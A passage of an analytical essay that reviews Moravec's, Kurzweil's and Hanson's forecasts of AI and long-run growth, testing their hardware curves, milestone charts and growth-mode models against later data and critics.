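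By the time $1,000 bought a brain's worth of operations, AI could hold a conversation, write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, but no household could buy a robot that did general housework as reliably as a person. Moravec was right that movement and hand-eye coordination would be among the last abilities machines acquired. But he expected machines to master the skills of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, before they reasoned like people, and AI acquired much of the reasoning without going through the earlier stages. That counts heavily against using evolution as a timetable, but much less against the retina estimate.

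He also underestimated how much developers would spend on AI. In 1998 he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to build one artificial human when "original-model humans" were so plentiful, and that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. David Villa, another commenter, objected that the first human-level system might quickly lead to better and cheaper ones, which would justify the expense. Moravec answered that too few people saw the need, and that he preferred to work "patiently towards AI around 2020". He put the cost of such a system at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and developers have since spent far more than that on single data centres.

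They needed the money mainly for training. Moravec had predicted that factories would train robots on central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, and copy the results into every robot. For robots with human-sized brains, the central computer would perform 10^17 operations a second. It could complete a training run of about 10^24 operations in a hundred days, but training Grok 4 took nearly 600 times as many operations.

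### Did hardware set the pace?

Moravec blamed the slow progress of early AI on what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew, so laboratories used falling prices to buy cheaper machines and more of them. They moved from computers costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000, with no gain in speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, transcribe speech and drive across country.

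Chess is his best evidence, because computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programs throughout the freeze. Ratings climbed steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of positions searched rose ten-million-fold, so the gain averaged about 80 points per doubling of positions searched. Some of the gain came from better ideas and stored openings, though, and chess is one of the fields Hanson had described as unusually dependent on computing power.

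The freeze is less convincing as a description of all AI. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* reports that the computation used by the largest AI systems doubled every two years before 2012. At that rate, it would have grown more than 30,000-fold over 30 years. Both claims can be true, since one concerns the largest systems and the other the machine an ordinary researcher used, but then Hanson's question about which of these drives progress becomes decisive. Moravec's own robots also improved during the freeze. Around 1970 the Stanford Cart could follow a white line, using a computer that did 250,000 calculations a second. By 1980, with a computer about four times as fast and a more complex program, it could map a room and find its way around obstacles, though it needed five hours to travel 30 metres.

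Progress after 1990 is hard to credit to hardware alone, because researchers changed their methods and their data at the same time. Sphinx II, the speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on about 115 MIPS, but it had also learned statistically from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

The record supports a weaker claim than Moravec's. A lack of computing power held back vision, speech and chess, and probably much else. But once robots had enough computing power by his own measure, they still didn't reach the stages he had predicted for that amount, so by then something else was limiting them.

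The boom that began in 2012 fits the same pattern. Abilities rose along with training compute, which is the strongest support Moravec's thesis has received. But according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, larger training runs had limited value until researchers found methods that could keep many chips busy at once. Moravec had run into that problem in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

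## Ray Kurzweil: evolution and computing on one accelerating curve

Ray Kurzweil treated evolution and computing as a single process that has been speeding up since life began, whereas Moravec compared them as two separate processes running at very different speeds. The idea of accelerating progress is older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams announced a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, starting from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later predicted that the curve of progress would turn vertical by 2025.

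### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of evolution produces methods that speed up the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. The main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Once people could make tools, technology continued the same process. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but he wrote that by 2001 fundamental changes took only a few years each.

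Kurzweil estimated that the rate of such changes doubled every decade, and he thought the doubling would itself get faster. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. A steady doubling every decade would give only about 15,000 years.

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. But when one approach reaches its limits, people switch to another, and he expected the chain of S-curves to add up to continued exponential growth. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) applies this pattern to the history of the universe, which it divides into six epochs. These are physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that merged intelligence through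 the universe. The Singularity is his name for a period of change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history.

### From the price of computing to 2045

To date his forecasts, Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

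A small model in the essay explains why. If V is price-performance and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, then V is proportional to W, and better computers help people add to W:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give exponential growth at the constant rate ab. Kurzweil then added N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge then increases at a rate proportional to N × V, so its exponential growth rate becomes abN, which rises as N does. The model has no diminishing returns, since a given amount of computing adds the same amount of useful knowledge however much people already know.

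The curve he fitted to the data, in calculations per second, is

speed per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2025.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's estimate. Ten billion people would together have 2 × 10^26 calculations per second.

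| $1,000 of computing matches | Calculations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| An insect | not given | by 2005 |
| A mouse | 2 × 10^13 | 2014 |
| One human | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 |
| All humans | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 |

The human dates are Kurzweil's own. The insect date comes from *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum's account of the book in Washington Monthly. The mouse date comes from applying Kurzweil's formula to a brain a thousandth the size of a human one. Drum thought computers needed a billionfold increase to go from insect to human, but on Kurzweil's curve the increase from 2005 to one human brain is about 400,000-fold.

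Kurzweil expected much of the necessary software to come from studying the brain. In his 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he predicted that researchers would work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years. His date for human-level AI, 2029, allows a few years after that. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that in 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. By his formula, $1,000 in 2045, long after the crossing date for one brain, would buy the power of about 120 million brains.

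### Testing the chart of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for putting biology and technology on the same curve is a chart of milestones from the first life to the computer. According to the source note *Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line.

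A list can produce such a line even if nothing has sped up. Suppose one notable event has happened every year for 10,000 years, and a historian lists fewer of the older ones:

| Listed event, years ago | Years to the next listed event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
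| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |

The historian has kept one event in 3,000 from the oldest 9,000 years, one in 300 from the next 900, and one in 30 from the next 90. On log-log axes these points lie almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of one, and events seem to crowd towards the present. More generally, if the share of events that people list is inversely proportional to the events' age, the average gap between listed events is proportional to age.

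Real lists of milestones follow this pattern closely. The physicist Theodore Modis combined thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and gives their dates in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). Chimpanzees and humans diverged 5.1 million years ago, 2.9 million years before the first stone tools. The Renaissance, 539 years before 2000, came 316 years before the industrial revolution. Across the list, the gap between one milestone and the next is between 35% and 90% of the earlier milestone's age, with a median of 51%.

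Technology surely changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. But the chart would look much the same whether change had sped up or people had recorded and remembered less of the distant past.

The line also doesn't match Kurzweil's own law. If the gaps had halved every decade, those of a thousand years ago would have been 10^30 times as long as today's. In Modis's list, the gaps grow only in proportion to their age. A line like that reaches zero at the present, no matter when someone draws it. Kevin Kelly made this point on his site The Technium, writing that the leap to infinity will always appear to be "just about now". Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended it to 2005 and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

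Kurzweil told both men that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, and that he meant the chart only to show past acceleration. That is a fair answer, but it means the milestones don't support his dates of 2029 or 2045, which depend on the computing curve and his schedule for software.

Others accused him of choosing events that fitted. Kurzweil (2006) replied that he had used fourteen lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most of their compilers were not writing about acceleration, yet the lists gave nearly the same line. This is good evidence that Kurzweil did not choose events to fit, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share. Modis's milestones also gave nearly the same line, but they add little evidence because they summarise much of the same data.

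The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of evolutionary branches. Kurzweil counted mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations, but Myers pointed out that anyone could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. Cows and primates had the same ancestors for the first few billion years, so their timelines would be identical over that period. Moravec's table of brain sizes has the same weakness.

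Modis accepts the milestones but expects the curve to bend. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that each added complexity in inverse proportion to the gap before the next. An exponential curve and an S-curve fitted the results about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the latest point. Their forecasts were very different:

| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
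| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis saw none of the five milestones that the exponential predicted, and concluded that change was at its peak. A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and expected the next in about 2050. AI arrived 14 years after the first milestone predicted by the exponential and ten years before the first predicted by the S-curve. One milestone instead of five is a poor result for the exponential. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, including 25 in his new dataset that ChatGPT suggested and he checked, and a quarter-century of data is very little for choosing between the curves.

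### Does intelligence get harder to understand?

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the software half of Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create an equivalent from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

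Allen and Greaves thought science was more likely to meet a "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. If so, each addition to W in Kurzweil's model takes more work than the one before, and the growth rate may fall even while computers improve.

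In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. One of those arguments, which he had summarised for Kelly in 2006, is that the compressed genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. In his view, most of the detail comes from repeating the same patterns, and researchers need only find the design.

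The size of the genome limits how long the inherited instructions can be. But even short instructions can be very hard to work out from their results, and these instructions work only with the machinery of a living cell to read them. An adult brain also contains what it has learned.

AI developers have since got much further by building systems from scratch than by understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would be slow, and the institute that Allen founded still estimates that human brain emulation is decades away. This has slowed AI less than they expected because developers can train software that nobody fully understands.

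AI self-improvement could still slow down if better systems become harder to design. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence required. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then make a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and all the improvements together would amount to no more than another doubling. Naam chose the square by analogy with other computing problems, so his example illustrates diminishing returns but does not measure them.

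### Running the curve backwards

Kurzweil's extension of a growth curve into the future can't be checked yet. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) instead extended one into the past. Sharov and Gordon counted only functional, non-repeated DNA, because some single-celled organisms have far more total DNA than humans. They plotted this amount on a logarithmic scale against the date when each major group of organisms appeared. The points lay close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 376 million years. Extending the line back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of genetic text, put the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, plus or minus 2.5 billion, which is well before the Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago.

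The obvious conclusion is that the growth rate was not constant, but Sharov and Gordon concluded that life began elsewhere and reached the young Earth through space. They argued that genomes should grow exponentially because evolution can copy and modify existing genes, which also help new ones become established. Because the earliest life lacked the machinery of modern cells, they thought it had evolved even more slowly than their line implies.

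By contrast, Koonin and Galperin had suggested in 2003 that evolution was much faster at first because the earliest organisms had no competitors. A constant rate is also made doubtful by punctuated equilibrium, the theory associated with the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, according to which species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. Sharov and Gordon answered that those bursts mostly affect the shapes of organisms over millions of years, while complexity builds up steadily over billions.

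They rejected the idea that bacteria, with genomes of about 500,000 base pairs, could have evolved within the first 500 million years after the Earth cooled. Growing from one base pair to that size takes 19 doublings, which would mean one about every 26 million years. That is 14 times faster than their trend line, but they describe bigger changes of pace themselves. They estimate that brains in the human family doubled in size about every 3 million years, more than a hundred times faster than genomes grew.

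Sharov and Gordon's figures for microbes are even stronger evidence against a constant rate. They estimate that genomes doubled every 756 million years in bacteria and every 1,080 million years in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The largest genomes they cite for these groups have 13 million and 5 million base pairs, respectively. At those rates, growth from one base pair would have had to begin 18 billion years ago for bacteria and 24 billion for archaea, before the Big Bang. The genomes in these lineages must therefore have grown faster earlier. Sharov and Gordon attribute the slow growth to constraints peculiar to microbes, but that means the rate depends on which organisms a researcher follows. Myers made a similar objection to Kurzweil's choice of milestones.

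They also rejected the Singularity, arguing that Kurzweil had confused one fast-growing technology with civilisation as a whole. They thought civilisation's complexity doubled about every 20 years and would continue to do so. Treating biology as a kind of Moore's law had led them to almost the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast. As the AI boom was beginning, they expected computers to bring less revolutionary progress than in the previous three decades.

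### How Kurzweil's dates have fared

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his figure for the brain by 2010, and they did in 2012, when Oak Ridge's Titan started up. His forecast of what $1,000 would buy was much further off. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips did about 9 × 10^13 operations a second at the end of 2025, about 1/220 of the 2 × 10^16 he had predicted for 2023. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 operations a second in about 2039.

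His formula gives 10^17 for the end of 2025, over a thousand times the actual figure. Measuring by cheaper gaming cards or at lower precision would close only a small part of the gap. Judging him by AI chips is fair because his curve assumed cheap arithmetic specialised for neural networks from 2000 onwards. His main error was expecting the doubling time to fall below a year and keep falling, when it actually grew longer.

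Kurzweil's forecast does better with a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2006 he gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and by the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips had nearly reached the bottom of it. Crossing the whole range would take six years on his curve, but eleven at the current rate of improvement.

His forecasts of what computers would do are harder to score. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reproduces his own marks for 147 predictions about 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (they came true in 2010 or 2011), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed 86% accuracy. He even defended a prediction about self-driving cars that he had marked wrong, pointing out that Google's test cars had driven 200,000 miles.

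A stricter grader would have given Kurzweil's predictions a lower score. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina for full-immersion virtual reality. Nothing like that was in ordinary use in 2009.

One of Kurzweil's best forecasts, made in 2001, was that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and could then read all the world's literature. Language models began to do something close to this around 2020. But they learned by training on text, while Kurzweil had called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario". He expected tiny robots to scan brains from the inside by 2030, and there is little sign of them.

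*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his sequel to the 2005 book, keeps his predictions for both 2029 and 2045. AI could still match humans at much intellectual work by 2029, but matching them at everything they can do by then looks much harder, because robots still lag far behind.

If AI does reach that level by 2029, cheap computing will be only part of the reason. Kurzweil's model included rising budgets only as something that made computers improve faster. He measured progress towards the brain by what $1,000 would buy, while Colossus 2 already has about 75,000 times the computing power he assigned to a brain.

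## Robin Hanson: brain growth as the first in a series of growth rates

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's forecasts in 1998, saw history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps in speed, whereas Kurzweil drew it as one smooth curve. Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of such periods, or growth modes, to two million years of world product, the total output of the human economy. He named the modes hunting, farming and industry. Each multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew at least a hundred times faster than the one before. For comparison, he began the series with the much slower growth of animal brains over half a billion years. If the pattern continues, the next mode will double the world economy every week or two.

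Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the paper. When he first announced the result in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In his May 2000 version, the source of the detailed figures below, the doubling time was between one and three weeks. In December he gave it in days, but wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

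### From fossils to a doubling time

Hanson took his figures for animals from *Exponential Evolution*, a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago. Since then the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and relative brain size about every 50 million. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by the 2/3 power of body volume. Larger animals have larger brains, but brain size rises more slowly than body size, so an animal eight times as large as another needs a brain only four times as large to have the same relative brain size. For more on the history of brain size, Hanson referred readers to Harry Jerison's *Brain Size and the Evolution of Mind* (1991).

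The largest brain grows both because bodies get larger and because brains get larger for a given body. In doublings per million years, the two trends add up to

1/50 + (2/3 × 1/70) = 0.0295

which is one doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 in all. Moravec's table of human ancestors gave a faster rate, one doubling every 20 million years.

This sum treats the heaviest animals and the brainiest ones as if they were the same. Blue whales weigh more than a thousand times as much as people, and people have far larger brains for their size, but no animal has both traits. The trend also describes only the record holders. Hanson acknowledged in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Hal Finney (2004) passed on to a futurist mailing list, that the typical animal has stayed about the same size while the range of sizes has widened.

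### Joining the modes

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) estimated it from population. Until the last few centuries most people lived near subsistence, so output rose roughly in step with population. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. He then looked for a small set of exponential curves to fit all 54 data points.

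| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Became dominant | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 550 million BC | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2020 | over 9.2 |

The last row looks odd, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years and industry began long before 2020. Both figures follow from the formula that Hanson used to join the modes. If x is the old mode and y the new one, then

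world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The power a sets how suddenly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the two modes add. If a is very large, world product follows whichever mode is larger, and the growth rate changes at once. If a is close to zero, each mode makes the other more productive, and the growth rate changes very slowly.

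The economy's growth rate is then an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When x equals y, the economy grows at about half the speed of the new mode. Hanson's formula puts that halfway point in 2020. In a mailing-list exchange in March 2000, Finney doubted that industry could sustain a 6.3-year doubling time. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, so the model implied a doubling every 15 years.

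The best fit gave a power of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for that from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. With those powers, the weight of farming as the new mode rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, and that of industry in about 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s.

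The industrial term is hard to interpret. Since it overtakes the farming term only in 2020, Hanson had to count much of today's non-farm economy as part of the old mode. He suggested that the new mode might be organised science, because the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, a time when world product took about a century to double. But if the industrial term is traced back to 1750 at its own growth rate, it is trillions of times smaller than the farming term and far less than what one person needs to live on. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the model implies the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

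### The next mode, and what brains add to the forecast

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives his estimates for the next doubling time, allowing for rounding: 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks.

To estimate when industry would end, Hanson assumed that it would last through as many doublings as an earlier mode. He counted doublings in two ways. One compares world product with what it would have been without the mode. The other counts only the doublings of the mode's own term while that term is the largest. Farming, for example, lasted 7.6 doublings, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each after 2020 would end in about 2067.

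| If industry lasts as long as | By growth in world product | By doublings of its own term |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 1996 | 2075 |
| Brain growth | 2072 | 2120 |

Hanson warned that brain size is not directly comparable with world product. He included it because it seemed to be the growth that mattered before there were people, since an economy like ours could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. When he announced a revision in April 2000, he wrote that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the last "if we count" brains as one of them.

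Leaving brains out would hardly change the predicted speed, because the estimate based on them, 2.1 weeks, lies between the other two. It would change the predicted dates much more. If a mode's length is measured by growth in world product, industry had already outlasted both farming and hunting when Hanson wrote, so only brain growth gives a date that was still in the future. By the other count, including brain growth delays the predicted start of the next mode by about half a century.

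Including brain growth also makes the speed-ups look more regular. Two similar ratios could easily be a coincidence, and three are better evidence, provided that Hanson was not free to choose among many trends. In his 2004 essay he added the distance between galaxies, which is set to double every ten billion years, 300 times more slowly than the size of the largest brains. This fits the pattern of speed-ups but not the pattern of doublings, since the universe has barely completed one. From the longer series he predicted a new growth mode within about seventy years, in which wealth would double every 7 to 16 days.

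### How well the model predicts

Hanson tested his model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. It forecast that world product would grow 22-fold by 2000, but in his data it grew 37-fold. The main error was in timing, because the shorter series put the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated industry's eventual doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 from the full series. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

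By 1900, though, the industrial transition had been under way for a century. Forecasting a new mode is harder, because the forecast has to come before the mode appears. Someone with Hanson's method and figures in 1700 could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups and predicted a mode that doubled every four to six years. That is close to Hanson's fitted 6.3 years but much shorter than the observed 15 years. The predicted dates would have been far too late. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, industry would have overtaken it in about AD 3200, and if it had lasted as many as brain growth, in about AD 9700.

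Some of the growth in the test also comes from an adjustment for new goods. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per head since then by four. This adjustment accounts for two of industry's nine doublings.

Since 2000 the economy has grown more slowly than the model implies. Hanson's fitted formula implies that world product would rise about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Adding DeLong's allowance for new goods, at its average rate since 1800, would raise the actual increase to only about 2.3-fold.

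The economy would also not reach a 6.3-year doubling time before the next growth mode was due. By the same formula, world product would still take about ten years to double in 2070. The forecast of a doubling time of one to three weeks therefore starts from a growth rate that the world has never had and might never reach if Hanson's dates are right.

### Hardware as a parallel

Hanson used no figures for computer hardware in these calculations, so his forecast would have been the same if hardware had improved half as fast. He turned to hardware afterwards, when he was looking for anything that might make such fast growth believable. He found it "at least suggestive" that computing power had doubled every one to two years for decades, and cited Moravec and Kurzweil for the prediction that a desktop computer would match a brain in the mid-2020s.

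The parallel is also loose. In Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small part of the economy that already grows at about its eventual speed. Hardware that doubles every year is more than twenty times too slow to be the start of a mode that doubles every two weeks. Even training compute, which doubles every five months, is about ten times too slow. Hanson noted that most fast-growing sectors slow down when the size of the whole economy limits them. Training compute will slow down for the same reason if its growth keeps depending on larger budgets.

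He expected machines to bring the next mode because they could replace human labour, which receives about 70% of world income. Land and energy take only a small share, so cheaper energy or the settlement of space could not speed up growth very much. Machines that could do nearly everything people do would remove the limit set by population, because factories can build machines as fast as the economy needs. In 2004 he thought that writing the software for such machines might take centuries, and he expected emulated brains to arrive first, within about fifty years.

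Not all growth models based on this mechanism reach the speeds in Hanson's forecast. He wrote that simple ones can easily give a doubling time of a month or a week. But a reader of his blog post *Testing My Growth Model* quoted another of his papers, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to 45%, a doubling every 18 months.

Finney found a more direct conflict. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) had put the switch to very fast growth about a century and a half away. Hanson concluded there that a single invention was unlikely to speed up the economy quickly, because the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. Finney wondered how Hanson reconciled that with the 2004 essay, which has growth rising from 8% a year in 2042 to 500% in 2046. The essay's argument about labour is a partial answer, since machines that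 replace workers would end the economy's dependence on them, unlike computers that only help them. It doesn't explain why firms would install the replacements within four years.

### How many modes?

The regular speed-ups depend on Hanson's choice of formula. When he tried a simple sum of exponentials, he needed four to fit human history, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The last two speed-ups are then only about 15-fold and 4-fold. Depending on which speed-up the next mode repeats, its doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years, and the dates for its arrival range from 1963 to 2162.

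Hanson preferred the three-mode version because he could find no natural meaning for a mode that doubles every 58 years. The data hardly favour it, since both versions have the same number of adjustable parameters and their average errors are 1.7% and 1.8%. On the data up to 1900, the four-mode version did much better, predicting 35-fold growth by 2000 when the actual figure was 37-fold. In a later article, which Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* summarises, Hanson used speed-ups of about 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry. If growth sped up by similar factors again, today's 15-year doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months.

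The early figures are also weak. Only a few population estimates cover the whole hunting mode, and its doubling time depends on when the growth began. If the same growth, from ten thousand people to four million, had started with *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago instead of two million years ago, the doubling time would be about 34,000 years. The speed-ups for hunting and farming would then be about 1,000 and 37 instead of 152 and 246, and the next mode could double every two days or every nine weeks, depending on which speed-up it matched.

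For later periods, DeLong relied on the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their earliest figures that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares McEvedy and Jones's data set with five others and finds that all six rest on educated guesswork.

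Hanson agrees that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor", and has looked to archaeology for another test. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he argues that his model implies growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a settlement in Jordan had features of farming villages 20,000 years ago. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure growth. A slow change to farming is also hard to reconcile with his own fit, in which farming replaces hunting in a few thousand years.

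Nobody has a good explanation for why each mode should grow faster than the last by a similar factor. Hanson suggested that each mode becomes possible only when the previous one reaches a certain scale. Farming may need a dense enough population of hunters, for example, and industry a large enough population of farmers. That could explain why the modes last for similar numbers of doublings, but not why growth then becomes about 150 times faster. *A note on historical economic growth* (Karnofsky, 2021) finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

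### Steps or a continuous curve

The main rival to a series of steps is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. If y is world product, then

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Growth is exponential when B is zero, but when B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which makes each doubling about 0.68 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a little over three times as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

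Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population in 1960, and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson's hyperbolic fit to world product reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, about six times that of his growth modes.

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the hyperbolic model a fairer test by adding random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift history by centuries. He fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. Most of the actual figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. He read the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could speed up dramatically or collapse, not as a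 literal forecast of infinite output.

Economic theory offers some support for hyperbolic growth. A larger population has more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and better technology can feed a larger population. Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain, because standard models produce it only when economists assume it. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

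His results also support Hanson in part. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break. The figures since 1990 have all been low compared with the model's predictions, which fits poorly with both his model and Hanson's, in which growth is still accelerating.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data behind the hyperbolic curve and found almost no evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. The economist Michael Kremer's widely used figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. This is closer to Hanson's view of the past, but unlike Hanson, Garfinkel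 concludes that there is less reason to expect another explosion of growth.

A commenter who had reviewed a draft replied that three exponentials need more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve and fit the data since 1500 very badly. He accepted that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up. His criticism applies more to abrupt steps than to Hanson's preferred model, in which the change to industry takes more than four centuries. That model also accelerates continuously from 1800 to the present. The two views differ mainly over the distant past, where the data are worst, and over whether a further speed-up needs something new.

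Karnofsky thinks a dramatic acceleration this century is plausible on either view. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a position for people who trust neither model. They give some probability to growth accelerating again, because it has become much faster over the course of history and nobody fully understands why, but they don't specify a date or a doubling time.

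## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

Moravec and Hanson used the growth of animal brains to measure speed, but the total computation of evolution can also serve as a target. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a large enough computer should be able to do the same by running the same kind of search. If so, that total is an upper limit on what AI needs, because engineers who found no better method could still use this one.

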